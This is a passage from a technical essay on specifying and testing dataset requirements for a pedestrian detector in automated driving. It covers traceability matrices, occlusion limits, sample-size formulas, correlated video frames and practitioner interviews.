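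The team wrote 20 data requirements, but the matrix has only 19 columns. It omits the requirement for both positive and negative examples. That requirement matters for ghost braking because the simulator showed only what the team had scripted, and the negative examples had little variety. Borg and colleagues found that adding images of a cylinder was essential for teaching the model to distinguish people from simple shapes. A later team that relied on the matrix would not see why it had to keep those images.

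The limit on missed pedestrians also leaves a gap, because a detector can meet it while missing many people who are only partly visible. SMIRK's detector may miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 m, and the matrix links this limit to a single data requirement, that all types of pedestrian appear. In the independent verification, the model missed a pedestrian in 165 of 92,592 images within 50 m, or 0.18%, which is far below the limit. It also missed 165 of the 1,031 pedestrians whose box touched the edge of the image, or 16%, which is more than twice the limit. The equal counts suggest that these are the same misses. Images with a pedestrian at the edge made up 0.5% of the verification set, and the data requirement that covers them calls for "different levels of occlusion" but sets no number.

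One of SMIRK's requirements limits runs of misses, which SR1 does not. The detector must miss a pedestrian at most once in 99% of sequences of five consecutive images. The published results, however, use a pass limit of 3% of sequences with two or more misses, instead of 1%. The complete system, which includes a component that rejects unfamiliar images, had two or more misses in 2.3% of sequences. Borg and colleagues count this as a pass, but it fails the requirement as written. A traceability matrix cannot reveal this discrepancy because it shows only that a link exists, so somebody still has to compare the numbers at both ends.

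A numerical requirement can also be weak because of where the number came from. SMIRK must identify pedestrians within 80 m with an accuracy of 93%, a figure the team took from a worked example in AMLAS. The team confirmed by testing that SMIRK performs adequately at that level, but did not derive the figure from the hazard of hitting a pedestrian.

### A ceiling that an empty set can meet

Abbaspour and colleagues give their dataset requirements explicit pass and fail rules. One requirement limits occlusion, the share of a pedestrian hidden by something else, to 70% for annotated pedestrians. Their test cases at 69.8%, 69.9% and 70.0% pass, and those at 70.1% and 70.2% fail. A sixth case, also at 70.0%, fails because the annotation is invalid.

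Formally, the tests apply this rule to a dataset *D*:

for every annotated pedestrian *i* in *D*: occlusion(*i*) ≤ 70%

A dataset with no hidden pedestrians meets the rule, and so does one with no pedestrians at all, because the rule limits what the data may contain but doesn't require it to contain anything. The rule could even make a dataset worse. If a pedestrian is 80% hidden, the easiest way to comply is to delete the bounding box, which leaves one more person unlabelled.

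The boundary tests check the validation program rather than the dataset. They confirm that the program distinguishes 70.0% from 70.1%, a difference no annotator could judge by eye in a photograph.

A ceiling on occlusion can still make sense if annotators cannot reliably label people who are mostly hidden. The team then also needs a minimum number of partly hidden pedestrians. It could require 300 independent pedestrians who are 30–50% hidden and another 300 who are 50–70% hidden. For anyone more than 70% hidden, it could mark the area so that training ignores it.

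Abbaspour and colleagues quote ISO/PAS 8800's distinction between verification, which confirms that something meets its specified requirements, and validation, which confirms that it meets the requirements of its intended use. A dataset with no hidden pedestrians would meet the ceiling on them and pass verification, but it should fail validation for a car that drives past parked vehicles.

Their other example requirements give numbers without deriving them. One requires at least 2,200 frames of real-world test data, which a camera recording ten frames a second would produce in 3 minutes and 40 seconds. Another requires 10,000 annotated images. They want reviewers to ensure that this number is statistically adequate for the ODD, but they do not show how to calculate whether it is.

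### Two requirements for the pedestrian detector

The maker of the pedestrian detector can avoid most of these problems by giving each requirement a quantity, a condition, a measurement and a pass rule. Two rows of its FMEA, the shortage of night images and the missing boxes on people in dark clothes, serve as examples.

Suppose the safety analysis allows the detector to miss 5% of encounters at night. An encounter is one approach by the car to one person. It counts as a miss if the detector has not reported the person in three consecutive images by the time the car is 25 m away. At 60 km/h, the highest speed in the ODD, a car braking at 8 m/s² needs 17.4 m to stop, which leaves the system just under half a second to react.

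| | Shortage of night images | Missing boxes on dark figures |
|---|---|---|
| Safety requirement | Miss at most 5% of night encounters, on lit and on unlit roads separately | Miss at most 5% of night encounters with people in dark clothes |
| Dataset insufficiency | Crews recorded too few people at night | Annotators overlooked people in dark images |
| Countermeasure | Schedule night drives on both kinds of road | Brighten the images and label them again |
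| Quantity | At least 1,000 training encounters on lit roads and 1,000 on unlit roads | At most 2% of people without a box |
| Condition | Sun more than 6° below the horizon; person within 60 m | The same, with dark clothes and a height of at least 40 pixels |
| Measurement | Calculate the sun's position from time and place; take street lighting from a map; count each approach once | A second team searches brightened images and lidar data without seeing the boxes, then draws 236 people at random, each from a different encounter |
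| Pass rule | Both counts reach 1,000 | At most one of the 236 has no box |

A dataset with only daytime images fails the night-image requirement, as does one that shows only lit streets. The maker cannot meet the labelling requirement by deleting boxes, because the second team looks for people rather than checking existing boxes. That team may still miss some of the same people, since lidar also has trouble with very dark materials. Filming volunteers in known positions would provide a further check.

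Because no formula gives the right number of training encounters, the maker could train the detector on 250, 500 and 1,000 encounters of each kind and plot the miss rate on separate night images. If the rate is still falling at 1,000, the maker should raise the requirement. The maker should also include this experiment in the trace from the safety requirement, so that a later engineer can see where the number came from.

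### How many encounters the test needs

A detector trained on data that meet both requirements could still miss too many people, so the maker has to test it. The size of the test set does follow from a formula, the same one that limited the possible share of wheelchair users in a dataset that contained none. Here *p* is the true miss rate, and (1 − *p*)ⁿ is the chance of no misses in *n* independent encounters. To support a miss rate below 5% at 95% confidence, the maker needs enough encounters that a detector with a miss rate of 5% would pass at most one time in twenty:

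0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 = 58.4

The maker therefore needs 59 independent encounters with no misses. A claim of 1% takes 299, and a claim of 0.1% takes 2,995. If the pass rule allows some misses, the test needs more encounters:

| Misses allowed | To support a rate below 5% | Below 2% | Below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 149 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 236 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 313 | 628 |

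The 236 people in the labelling requirement come from this table.

The smallest test, which allows no misses in 59 encounters, often rejects good detectors. A detector with a true miss rate of 1% has only a 55% chance of passing it, but an 87% chance of passing a test that allows up to two misses in 124 encounters. The maker should choose the rule before testing, because choosing it afterwards would make it easier for a bad detector to pass.

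Repeated testing has the same effect. A detector with a miss rate of 5% passes the 59-encounter test about 5% of the time, so it has about a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts with new encounters each time. Reusing the same encounters is worse, since developers can correct those particular misses without improving the detector elsewhere.

Each claim also needs enough encounters in the conditions it covers. If 55 of the 59 took place on lit streets, the test would provide almost no evidence about unlit roads. One encounter can count towards several claims. For example, a person in dark clothes on an unlit road counts towards both safety requirements in the table.

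### Why video frames are not independent

A camera records 59 frames in about six seconds, and all of them may show the same dark coat against the same hedge, so the detector will tend to miss the person in most of them or in hardly any. Statisticians estimate how many independent observations such data are worth. If *N* frames come from encounters of *m* frames each, the effective number is

*N* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

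where ρ is the correlation between the detector's results in two frames of the same encounter. It is 0 if the results are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. Suppose the maker has 2,000 frames from 50 encounters, with 40 frames each, and ρ is 0.8. The effective number is 2,000 / 32.2, or about 62. If the detector made no misses, an analyst who counted frames would claim a miss rate below 0.15%, while the 50 encounters support only a claim of below 5.8%.

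SMIRK's verification set has 208,884 images, but the pedestrians in them come from 1,848 scripted scenarios with only three human figures. The effective sample size for testing whether the detector works on people it has never seen is therefore closer to three than to 1,848.

Encounters can also depend on each other. If the maker films all 59 encounters in one evening with the same four volunteers on one road, an unusual streetlight or coat could affect many of them. The maker would do better to use separate drives, with a different person and street for each encounter.

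### Practitioners' difficulties

*Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues, 2023) examines problems with requirements, using the same group interviews as Heyn and colleagues' study of annotation. Breaking requirements down into smaller ones came up in all seven sessions, and 90% of the 19 participants discussed it. Participants could often work out how accurate the perception system had to be for a driving function, but they found it harder to derive requirements for the data and annotations from that.

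Coverage was also hard to define. One participant asked how a team would know it had "not just enough children, but also enough variety of children". Other participants said that annotators label rare situations inconsistently. For instance, during a lane change it may be unclear which lane each vehicle is in.

One participant thought engineers could not capture an autonomous vehicle's behaviour by breaking requirements down from the top. They would instead start with rough requirements and refine them through road tests. This approach fits the repeated cycle in ISO/PAS 8800, as long as the team keeps a separate set of encounters for the final test.

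The interviews took place between December 2021 and April 2022, before ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, so they cannot show whether the specification has made the work easier. Most participants came through open calls to the Swedish car industry and personal contacts.

One remedy is to link the dataset directly to the ODD. A participant described sorting camera images by ODD condition to find missing data, then selecting more images from conditions in which the model does poorly. This method depends on everyone using the same definitions. A separate study by Heyn and colleagues, summarised by Habibullah and colleagues, found ambiguous ODDs, missing documentation and too little involvement of the engineers who develop the driving functions. If recording crews count every drive after sunset as night, but the ODD counts only drives after the end of twilight, the crews could report 1,000 night encounters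 when far fewer meet the ODD's definition. Tagging images according to the ODD's definitions would prevent this and immediately show when a condition newly added to the ODD has no images.

A capability graph can help with the breakdown itself. Engineers draw the driving function at the top and connect it to the abilities it depends on, continuing until they reach something that data can support. For the pedestrian detector, one branch might read:

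Brake for a pedestrian → judge whether the paths will cross → locate the person → distinguish a dark coat from a dark road → training images of dark coats at night, with correct boxes

At each arrow, the team can ask what performance the next ability needs. For example, it could measure how much a 1 m position error delays braking and use the result to set a limit on box errors. The team still has to get these numbers from calculations, simulations or trial training runs, because the graph does not provide them.
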